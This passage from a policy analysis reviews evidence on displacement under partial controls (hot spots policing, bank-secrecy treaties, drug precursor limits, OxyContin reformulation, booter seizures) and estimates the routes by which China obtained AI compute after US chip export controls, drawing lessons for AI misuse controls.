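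Reported property crimes rose by an estimated 990 across the city, while violent crimes fell by 177, about 60 of them homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that motive matters, because a thief who finds a police officer on one street still wants money and can try the next, while a fight that a patrol prevents may not happen later or elsewhere.

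Braga and colleagues object that the trial grouped robbery, which they class as violent crime, with property crime and left out burglary and some kinds of theft, making the comparison between the two types of crime less clear. They also think treated streets lay so close to control streets that patrols probably affected both. Blattman and colleagues had tried to address this by using only distant streets as the comparison, but the statistics are difficult because many streets lie near several treated ones. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024), a reanalysis of the trial, warns that ordinary t-tests can be misleading here and that very high t-values should not count as proof of displacement. The contrast between property and violent crime is plausible, but it needs testing in a second trial of similar size.

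### Other trials since the early reviews

Medellín, Colombia, ran a trial on nearly the same scale. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), which reanalyzes the trial, reports that 384 of 967 hot spots received at least 105 minutes of patrol a day for six months, up from about an hour. In Blattman and colleagues' summary, the original results showed small direct effects and no sign of diffusion, but the total effect was too uncertain to rule out displacement.

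Findings elsewhere are mixed. In Dallas, violent crime fell by 11% in the targeted hot spots during the first year of a long-running plan, and according to *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* the evaluators found no spatial displacement, though they did not assign the hot spots at random. In Newark, New Jersey, Braga and colleagues report that a foot-patrol operation reduced violence overall in the surrounding blocks but displaced robbery to nearby blocks and to hours when the officers were off duty. That fits the idea that crimes committed for money are more likely to move. The randomized trial in Philadelphia fits it less well. Foot patrols there cut violent street crime by 23%, and some of it moved nearby, though less than the patrols prevented.

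Patrols can also lose their effect while they are still running. Sorg, Haberman and colleagues reanalyzed the Philadelphia data and found that deterrence wore off during the experiment in beats that officers staffed for 22 weeks. A short trial may therefore overstate the effect of permanent monitoring.

A trial in Rajasthan, India, shows that displacement does not always cancel a measure's benefits. Police set up drunk-driving checkpoints at 147 of 213 locations, chosen at random. Blattman and colleagues report that drunk drivers took other routes, but Braga and colleagues report that night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%.

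### What a buffer zone cannot show

All of these estimates depend on where the researchers looked. The surrounding buffer extended about two blocks in Jersey City and 250 meters in Bogotá's main estimates, so neither would have captured crime that moved across the city. If the control area is the rest of the city, as it was in Camden, such displacement also distorts the comparison. In the displacement example above, if 33 crimes had moved to the control area and none to the buffer, displacement would be complete, yet the buffer would show no increase, and the extra crimes in the control area would make the target look slightly more successful.

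A larger buffer does not solve the problem, because it takes in more unrelated crime, and a few dozen displaced offenses cannot be distinguished from the normal variation. Ratcliffe and Breen recommend drawing the buffer around places where offenders would plausibly go, even if those places are not next to the target. For example, a dealer who leaves one housing project may cross an industrial district to reach another.

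Changes of method are even harder to detect, because the new activity may not look like the old one. Ratcliffe and Breen cite a study of Philippine customs by Yang (2008), one of the few to look beyond geography. When the authorities tightened one set of import procedures, importers mainly switched to other ways of avoiding duties. A researcher who counted only evasion by the original method would have judged the tighter procedures a success. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tests they reviewed covered only immediate movement to nearby places.

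An AI company could easily make a similar mistake if it bans a user and then looks only for new accounts with the same payment card. This is like looking for displaced crime only on the blocks next to a hot spot. The company would miss a user who paid a reseller or downloaded an open-weight model.

### Do the policing results carry over to AI?

The best reason to think these findings apply to AI is that many people who misuse it probably act on impulse. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with harassing a former partner may drop the idea after a refusal, much as a fight that a patrol interrupts may not resume. Another reason is that users of hosted models, like offenders in Jersey City, rarely know where the monitoring ends. Automated monitors can also screen every request, whereas officers in Bogotá were present for only about 12% of the day even on the treated streets.

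But most of the reasons Jersey City's offenders gave for staying put do not apply online. A scammer does not need to live near a server, and no rival will attack him for opening an account with another company. He may have to spend time adapting his prompts to a different model or learning to run one himself, but these are small obstacles compared with a dealer's fear of being killed.

Comparing Jersey City with Bogotá suggests that displacement depends on more than motive. Most prostitutes and drug dealers in Jersey City did not move, although they worked for money and so had a lasting motive. Their trade depended on local contacts and territory. Thieves in Bogotá had a similar motive but could steal phones just as easily on the next street. Displacement seems most likely when the motive persists and moving is easy. Online fraud meets both conditions, so the Bogotá result for property crime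 is probably a better guide to the effect of account bans than the average in the reviews.

A company that trains a frontier model cannot move its data center as easily as a thief changes streets, and in that respect it resembles the dealers in Jersey City. But it also has money, staff and time to plan, and a strong enough motive can justify a very expensive move. The policing trials included few such actors, so they are weak evidence about how a determined state or company would respond to controls on chips.

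Banning someone from a service is also much weaker than arresting them. Part of the diffusion in Jersey City probably came from jailing people who had worked on both sides of the boundary, whereas a banned user can immediately try every other service. Only a measure that removes the person, or something they need whichever route they take, would have the same effect.

Hot spots policing works partly because a large share of crime happens on a small share of streets, which stay in place. The harm from AI misuse may be just as concentrated, but among people and organizations that can move. If casual users quit and the few who do most of the harm carry on elsewhere, a trial that counted offenders rather than harm would greatly overstate how well the monitoring worked.

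AI companies could run similar trials. A provider might apply stricter identity checks to a random half of its new accounts and use payment and device records to see how many people came back under another name. If several providers shared those records, they could follow people from one service to the next. The researchers in Bogotá could look for displacement because the police kept records for every street in the city, including those with no extra patrols. Nobody keeps comparable records of what people do with open-weight models, so the trials would miss displacement to models that people download.

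## Natural experiments with partial controls in finance, drugs and online services

The policing trials could track crime only over a short distance. In some other markets, records also cover the routes that a control left open. Banks report foreign deposits in most large financial centers, death certificates name the drugs involved in an overdose, and internet sensors count attacks no matter which website sold them.

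Nobody assigned the controls in these markets at random, so researchers rely on natural experiments. A government or company makes a change for its own reasons, and the change affects some people, places or periods more than others. If the more and less affected groups were on similar paths beforehand, a gap that opens afterward is evidence of the control's effect. Controls in four markets work much like those on AI: treaties that apply country by country, limits on a key input, a safer version of a product, and the closure of websites that sell a service.

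### Bank-information treaties

Tax havens attract foreign savers partly because their banks do not tell the savers' home governments about the accounts. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, pressed each haven to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information and threatened sanctions against those that refused. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. But a haven could meet the target and still have no treaty with most countries, and almost a third of the 2009 treaties were between two havens, which did not help any country collect tax. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, counted about 1,000 treaties and equivalent legal changes between 2004 and mid-2011, out of the around 11,000 needed to connect all 52 havens to every country.

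The treaties were also weak where they applied. A tax authority could request information only about a particular taxpayer, and only if it already had a well-documented suspicion. The United States made 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential quarterly figures on the deposits that residents of each country held in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries and havens that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some deposits belonged to companies that the treaties did not affect, so if tax evaders owned half of the total, their deposits fell by about 22%.

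Most of the deposits that left seem to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, grew by 60%, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%. When France signed a treaty with one haven, French deposits rose by an average of 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with France, but did not rise in those that had one. In one case reported in newspapers, the adviser to one of France's richest people suggested moving undeclared Swiss money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

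These estimates imply a displacement rate of roughly 0.8. Suppose French residents have 100 units of deposits in havens, 10 of them in Switzerland. A treaty with Switzerland removes about 14% of the Swiss deposits, or 1.4 units, and raises deposits in the other havens by about 1.2%, or 1.1 units. The margin of error runs from almost no displacement to complete displacement, but total haven deposits stayed flat, which suggests that the true rate is high.

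Money that moves to a haven without a treaty also inflates the comparison group, as crime does when it moves into a policing study's control area. Johannesen and Zucman allowed for this, and the estimated effect of a treaty hardly changed. They also found no effect on deposits between banks, which are unrelated to personal tax evasion, so a general decline in the havens that signed treaties is an unlikely explanation. The effect was clearest from two quarters after a treaty was signed and did not fade during the period the data cover. Deposits were about 17% lower once more than three quarters had passed.

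The total could stay flat even if some people stopped evading tax, because they could declare an account and leave the money where it was. Swiss records show that the share of interest European account holders declared to their home governments rose after 2006, but no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland. Governments of rich countries reported collecting almost €14 billion more from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. Johannesen and Zucman calculate that this corresponds to about $350 billion of newly declared assets, or roughly 6% of household wealth in havens.

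Most evaders, weighted by wealth, neither moved nor declared their money. In the choice model, people behave this way when the expected penalty is small, even if a good substitute is available. The modest displacement may therefore reflect weak monitoring more than difficulty in moving money. A stricter treaty with the same gaps could have displaced more money.

Under a separate European measure, the Savings Directive, some havens withheld tax on interest paid to EU residents. Displaced deposits went only to havens outside both the directive and the treaty network, such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Johannesen and Zucman therefore recommend an agreement that covers every haven at once. Such an agreement would close the gaps between countries, but the directive also did not tax shares, and a saver could avoid it by holding an account through a shell company in Panama. Almost a quarter of all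 haven deposits belonged to companies registered in other havens. Identity rules for cloud providers could similarly miss customers who use providers in countries without such rules or who buy through shell companies.

### Methamphetamine ingredients

Chip controls restrict an input, so their closest parallel among illegal drugs is control of precursors, the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these chemicals. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

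Dobkin and Nicosia compare the market with its own earlier trend, when use had been rising. Before-and-after comparisons are usually weak, but it is hard to think of another event that would triple a drug's price and remove most of its purity at the same time. They also track users of the final product, so if producers had found another source of chemicals, admissions would have stayed up. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

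The price returned to its earlier level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests recovered more slowly and were close to their earlier levels after 18 months. Use may have recovered more slowly than the price because the drug was still weak, so the same money bought less of it, or because some people had lost the habit.

A temporary fall can still prevent a lot of harm, and it counts as suppression even if the market survives. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered at a steady pace over 18 months, the disruption prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions.

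Later state-level controls had a narrower effect. Several states restricted over-the-counter medicines that contain precursors, and they did so at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without restrictions. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no evidence that a stricter law, which required a prescription for such medicines, changed the price of methamphetamine. They conclude that prescription laws can close small local laboratories but are unlikely to change use much, because production may move out of state.

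Laboratory counts cover only the monitored route, and buyers may have noticed no change. The 1995 disruption visibly affected buyers because it reduced the supply of the drug itself, and producers took time to replace what they had lost.

The fentanyl market shows signs of a similar shock. Research reported in Small Wars Journal found that the drug became scarce in some areas, and much less pure, after China acted against the export of precursors to Mexico. Fentanyl is hard to control this way because producers can make it almost anywhere and a tiny quantity is enough for a dose.

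Drug producers use up precursor chemicals with every batch, so an interruption in supply reduces output quickly. Chips keep working for years, so a ban on new sales leaves existing owners with all the computing power they had before. But a new chemical supplier is much easier to find than a new manufacturer of advanced chips.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid, oxycodone, over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill got the whole dose at once and could snort or inject it. In 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that is hard to crush or dissolve, and that August it stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. Patients who swallowed the new pill whole got the same pain relief as before.

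The new pill permanently replaced the old one nationwide, but other opioids and heroin were still available. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, point out that Purdue was the only legal manufacturer, so no competitor could sell the old version. Any displacement therefore had to come from users switching drugs. In the methamphetamine market, by contrast, producers could restore the original product.

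Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, while the heroin death rate more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. To test whether the two were connected, Alpert and colleagues compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change, which ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. States with more misuse had more people whom the new pill could push toward other drugs.

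Before 2010, heroin deaths were no more common in states with high OxyContin misuse than in other states, and the trends were nearly identical. From 2011, heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where misuse had been highest. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse, annual heroin deaths rose by 3.1 per 100,000 people, or about three extra deaths a year for every 1,000 fewer people misusing OxyContin.

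Alpert and colleagues attribute as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill. This figure comes from their estimate that heroin deaths would have risen by 21% in a state with no OxyContin misuse, compared with 101% nationally. No such state existed, so the 80% is an extrapolation and less reliable than the comparison between real states.

Many other drug policies changed around 2010. Florida, for example, closed clinics that had sold opioids on a huge scale, including to people from other states. The estimated effect of the new pill on heroin deaths was about the same without Florida in the data, and somewhat smaller but still significant without Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths once Alpert and colleagues accounted for OxyContin, which also suggests that the new pill was responsible.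 Some medical researchers object that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight increase in deaths from 2007, but argue that it does not explain why the trend broke so sharply in 2010.

The net effect on overdose deaths is less certain. Deaths from natural and semisynthetic opioids such as oxycodone may have fallen, while deaths from synthetic ones such as fentanyl may have risen. Alpert and colleagues found no overall reduction in overdose deaths in the first three years, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise or a fall. If the net effect was zero, displacement multiplied by relative harm, measured by deaths, was about 1.

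Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey in which researchers asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded to the new pill. A third said they had replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% said they had stopped using drugs altogether. This suggests that about 11 people switched for every one who quit, a displacement rate of about 0.9. However, the respondents came from treatment programs, so they were probably more dependent on opioids than the average person who misused the drug, and less able to stop.

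By the same extrapolation, heroin deaths attributable to the new pill rose from 0.37 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 0.94 in 2012 and 1.10 in 2013. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states for longer and concluded that the reformulation had stimulated illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. Alpert warned the American Economic Association that the early results might not be the whole story, because a pill that is hard to abuse may also stop some people from starting, and that benefit would take years to appear.

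For AI, the closest parallel is a user who loses access to a hosted model and downloads one without safeguards. People who depended on OxyContin physically needed a replacement, but most chatbot users do not. The comparison fits better for someone whose income depends on the tool, such as a professional fraudster.

### Seizures of DDoS-for-hire websites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, often for less than $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. In December 2022, police in several countries began the largest operation yet against booters. They seized the web addresses of 48 services, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized the addresses of 11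 services, including nine whose addresses they had seized before.

An operator whose address was seized could buy a new one within hours, and one booter escaped because both its address and its servers were outside the United States. The two biggest booters, which carried out more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of seizures.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40% for about six weeks at most. The paper uses four sets of weekly counts covering two years. Two came from decoy servers that imitate the misconfigured machines many booters use, one from the security company Netscout, and one from the totals that booters publish to attract customers. The last column below converts the coefficients from the paper's statistical models, which allow for the usual trend and time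 of year, into percentages.

| Source of the count | Attacks a week before | Attacks a week after | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | 300,000 | 240,000 | −1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

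UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet, and booters typically rely on UDP. The effect was therefore concentrated in the kind of attack that booters sell, as we would expect if the seizures caused it. Its size is uncertain, though, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Two of the four datasets also recorded a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no police operation, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit. Even if attacks fell by 40% for the full six weeks, the operation prevented only about two and a half weeks' worth of attacks.

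Just over half of the booters seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. Their new sites looked much like the old ones but attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits. The number of attacks was nevertheless back to normal by February, so counting only visits to the seized services and their replacements would have greatly overstated the police's effect on the market. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by members of the research team, attributes the recovery to scattered smaller services. Customers could also have switched to other methods of attack.

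After the second wave, all 11 of the seized booters returned, typically within two days, and none of the datasets showed a significant change in attacks. Operators had learned from the first wave. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States, where police could get them suspended most easily, had fallen from 88% to 69%. Another 23 services had closed for good after the first wave, so those left for the second were more determined. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the least committed operators.

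Broader measures against the same market have had longer-lasting effects. In 2016 HackForums, then the main meeting place for buyers and sellers, closed its booter section and banned advertisements. Collier, Thomas and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* that attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. Some of the trade moved to a new forum, which gathered almost 800 members before closing in 2018. Collier and colleagues estimate that a US operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with 15 seizures, cut attacks by a third for at least 10 weeks, but Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks recovered in only about six weeks.

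Police also tried to make customers less sure which sites were safe. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let visitors register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. They drew about 7,000 visits over two months, but interest faded within a week or so of the peak. An earlier campaign worked better. Search advertisements warned people in Britain who looked for booters that attacks were illegal, and attacks on British targets stayed level for six months while they rose elsewhere. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

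Resellers of access to AI models, like booters, are cheap to set up and easy to rename. Some booters depended on larger ones to carry out their attacks. Ten services received 97% of the automated orders that reached the seized sites. If access to AI models is similarly concentrated, closing a few wholesale accounts could do more than closing many small storefronts, at least until the resellers found another supplier.

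### Comparing the results

The table compares the four markets. It lists the state laws on methamphetamine ingredients separately from the 1995 disruption because the two differed so much in coverage.

| Control | Coverage and main gap | Quality of the substitute | Displacement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-information treaties | About 1,000 of 11,000 possible links; havens without a treaty were open | Almost as good: the same service in another haven | Around 0.8, very imprecise; total deposits flat | No fading by mid-2011, when the data end |
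| Disruption of methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Supply of key chemicals; producers could find new sources | Much worse at first, almost as good after 18 months | Small at first, nearly complete later | 4 months for price, about 18 for use |
| State limits on the same ingredients | Medicines sold within the state; production elsewhere was open | Probably good: drugs from outside the state | 36% fewer laboratories; no price effect found for a prescription law | Not established |
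| OxyContin reformulation | One product, nationwide; heroin and other opioids were open | Similar effect on the user, but more dangerous | About 0.9 in a small survey; no detectable fall in overdose deaths | Heroin deaths still rising after 3 years |
| Booter seizures | About half of services; the two biggest survived | Almost as good, and cheap | Partial for six weeks, then nearly complete | About 6 weeks; no clear effect from the second wave |

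Suppression seems to have lasted longer when suppliers took longer to replace what they had lost. Booter operators needed a new web address and some time to win customers, and attacks recovered in weeks. Methamphetamine producers needed a new supply of chemicals, and use of the drug took more than a year to recover. By the same reasoning, controls on advanced chips should suppress activity for longer than account bans, because so few companies make the chips. Two markets are not enough to establish this as a rule.

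Even that delay disappeared when a good substitute was already available. Depositors could use another haven as soon as a treaty was signed, and people who misused OxyContin could buy heroin without waiting for a new supply to develop. The OxyContin case also shows that measures of coverage can be misleading, because the control applied to every new pill of that brand but to only one of several drugs that met the same need.

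In every market, activity fell further or for longer on the monitored route than it did overall. The controls looked more effective when measured by laboratory counts, visits to seized websites and OxyContin misuse than by prices, attacks and deaths. The methamphetamine disruption of 1995 comes closest to an exception, because it reduced use of the drug for a time.

Evidence from four markets cannot establish a typical displacement rate. The markets are not a random sample, and researchers are more likely to study controls that caused visible disruption, or became notorious for moving a problem elsewhere, than controls that discouraged people from starting. The outcomes also cannot be meaningfully averaged, because displaced dollars, heroin deaths and ten-minute attacks on gamers' connections have no common unit, and the studies tracked them for periods ranging from weeks to years.

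A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Methamphetamine use stayed well below its earlier level for months after the 1995 disruption, which is evidence that people don't always find a substitute at once. The OxyContin case is evidence that a fall in misuse of a dangerous product doesn't always make people safer.

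## Where China's computing power came from after chip exports were restricted

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the largest partial control on compute so far. They target China's access to chips regardless of use, so a Chinese company that runs a shopping app on smuggled chips evades them just as a weapons laboratory would. The case is therefore good evidence on displacement, but not on whether risky activity rose or fell.

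After the controls began, Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips that the rules allowed, smuggled chips, or chips made in China, or they could rent chips in other countries. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how much computing power each route had supplied by about the end of 2025. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. The H100 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

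### Chips designed to fit the rules

The 2022 rule applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the restricted A100 and H100 at arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the US Commerce Department restricted those too, in October 2023. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model with 2.8 million hours of H800 time. ChinaTalk suspects the true figure is higher, but the 116,000 H800s running together could supply 2.8 million hours in a day.

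The 2023 rule set a much stricter limit on arithmetic power, so Nvidia designed the H20. It has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 but can move data in and out of memory very quickly. Memory speed matters a lot for inference, and the H20 is arguably better at it than an H100, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s, before the United States began to require a license in April 2025.

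Chinese customers legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies, including 378,000 from these three Nvidia designs. Most of the rest were A100s delivered before the controls took effect. In the choice model, the H800 was a substitute with a quality, q, close to 1. The H20's q was about 0.15 for training, which depends heavily on arithmetic speed, and perhaps above 1 for inference. The second rule therefore limited training more than it limited the use of finished models.

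Suppliers can design chips around a published numerical limit. Nvidia did so openly and legally, and the government took a year to close the first gap and 18 months to close the second.

### Smuggled chips

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun only in 2024, after the stricter rule had widened the gap between the chips Chinese companies wanted and those they could legally buy. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Sellers told reporters that they used shell companies abroad and relabeled shipments as tea or toys. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but sellers' claims about stock are unreliable.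 CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, had $55 million a year for enforcement.

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately from the supply side and the buyer side.

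For diversion, it listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or gone to China. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

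Epoch AI then discounted these figures for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of all smuggling had been detected, which makes the true total about four times the known one. If only a tenth had been detected, the true total would be ten times the known one. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the rate for chip smuggling. Its median estimate of the true total was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

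Epoch AI estimated the number of resold chips by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, but some sold a few dozen chips a month and others filled orders for thousands. After allowing for buyers who arranged their own imports, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is narrower than either estimate's own, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely unrelated. The methods probably share some errors, because both rely on journalists' reports and five cases appear in both.

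ChinaTalk arrived at a lower median of 452,000, partly because it assumed that fewer of the chips came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Its rough agreement with Epoch AI is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 on news of the Supermicro case alone.

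Customs records provide a check independent of news reporting. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce this gap if exporters hid the destination and importers declared the goods on arrival. Importers had little reason to hide the chips because selling them is legal in China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be the chips missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites, so adding them to the other cases could count some chips twice. Two countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

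Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had done so (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). The Justice Department is still investigating.

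The H20 restriction of April 2025 comes closest to a clean test of displacement, because it cut off one source of chips on a known date. Until then, Chinese companies had been buying H20s equivalent to roughly 45,000 H100s a quarter. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The similar quantities suggest one-for-one displacement, but smuggling was already substantial, so some of those chips would have arrived anyway. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to ease when Washington lifted the restriction in July, which is consistent with buyers having used them to replace H20s.

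### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk counts 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese chip companies. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of them, and nine smaller companies supplied most of the rest.

Many of these chips were only partly Chinese. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder, estimated that Huawei got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Some of the displacement was therefore a shift from finished foreign chips to foreign parts.

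In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips that year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, but less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia would ship. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile is running out. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

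### Chips rented abroad

Renting is the largest of the four routes and the least certain. Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centers, including American ones, throughout the period the estimates cover. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for data centers that supply significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

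*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples of Chinese companies getting computing power from abroad. The Shanghai startup INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarizes.

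ChinaTalk added up the known and reported projects, allowed for undiscovered ones, and reached a median estimate of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The four big American cloud providers all declined to say how much of their compute served Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million. The lower bound comes from news reports about particular deals, and the upper bound is nearly all the compute left to rent after American AI developers took their share. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound.

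It is also unclear how useful rented chips are for training. The size of each site is more likely to limit training than the delay in sending data over long distances, because a million chips spread over dozens of data centers cannot easily work on one model. ChinaTalk argues that the delay probably rules out large training runs, but the delay between China and Malaysia matters little once the data are in Malaysia. Engineers have carried data there on hard drives, and Alibaba and ByteDance already train models in the region.

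From the US government's point of view, a shift to rented chips may do less harm than a shift to smuggled ones, because a provider can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. Tan adds that uses such as autonomous weapons need chips to be physically present, and that US intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreign customers from US cloud providers.

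### How much compute the controls removed

Together, the four routes come to about 2.84 million H100-equivalents.

| Route | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million |

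ChinaTalk compares this with about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China has access to about 14% of the total. To work out how much the controls removed, we also need the share China would have had without them, which nobody has observed. The next table uses assumed shares of 15%, 20% and 25% (3, 4 and 5 million H100-equivalents). Its second row uses Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and its third uses King's lower bound for rented chips.

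| Estimate of actual compute | Total | If 15% without controls | If 20% | If 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's medians | 2.84 million | −5% | −29% | −43% |
| With 660,000 smuggled (Epoch AI) | 3.05 million | +2% | −24% | −39% |
| With 670,000 rented (King) | 2.49 million | −17% | −38% | −50% |

The result depends more on the assumed share than on which estimate is used, but the estimates are also very imprecise. With an assumed share of 20%, the two ends of ChinaTalk's overall range give a 55% reduction and a 20% increase.

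Only about 63,000 H100-equivalents were bought before the controls, and the other 2.78 million came by routes the controls left open. If China would otherwise have had 4 million, the controls removed about 3.94 million from the watched route, and the displacement rate was 2.78/3.94, or 0.71. The rate would be 0.95 if the assumed share were 15% and 0.56 if it were 25%. All three rates are upper limits, because Chinese companies would have made or rented some chips anyway. If they would have made or rented 1 million H100-equivalents without the controls, the 0.71 rate falls to 0.61, though the net reduction is still 29%.

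These calculations assume that the controls did not change the number of chips in the world, which is reasonable while manufacturers can sell everything they make. When Chinese orders stalled in early 2026, Nvidia switched production capacity to chips for American customers, according to IFP, a US think tank.

### What China's share might have been

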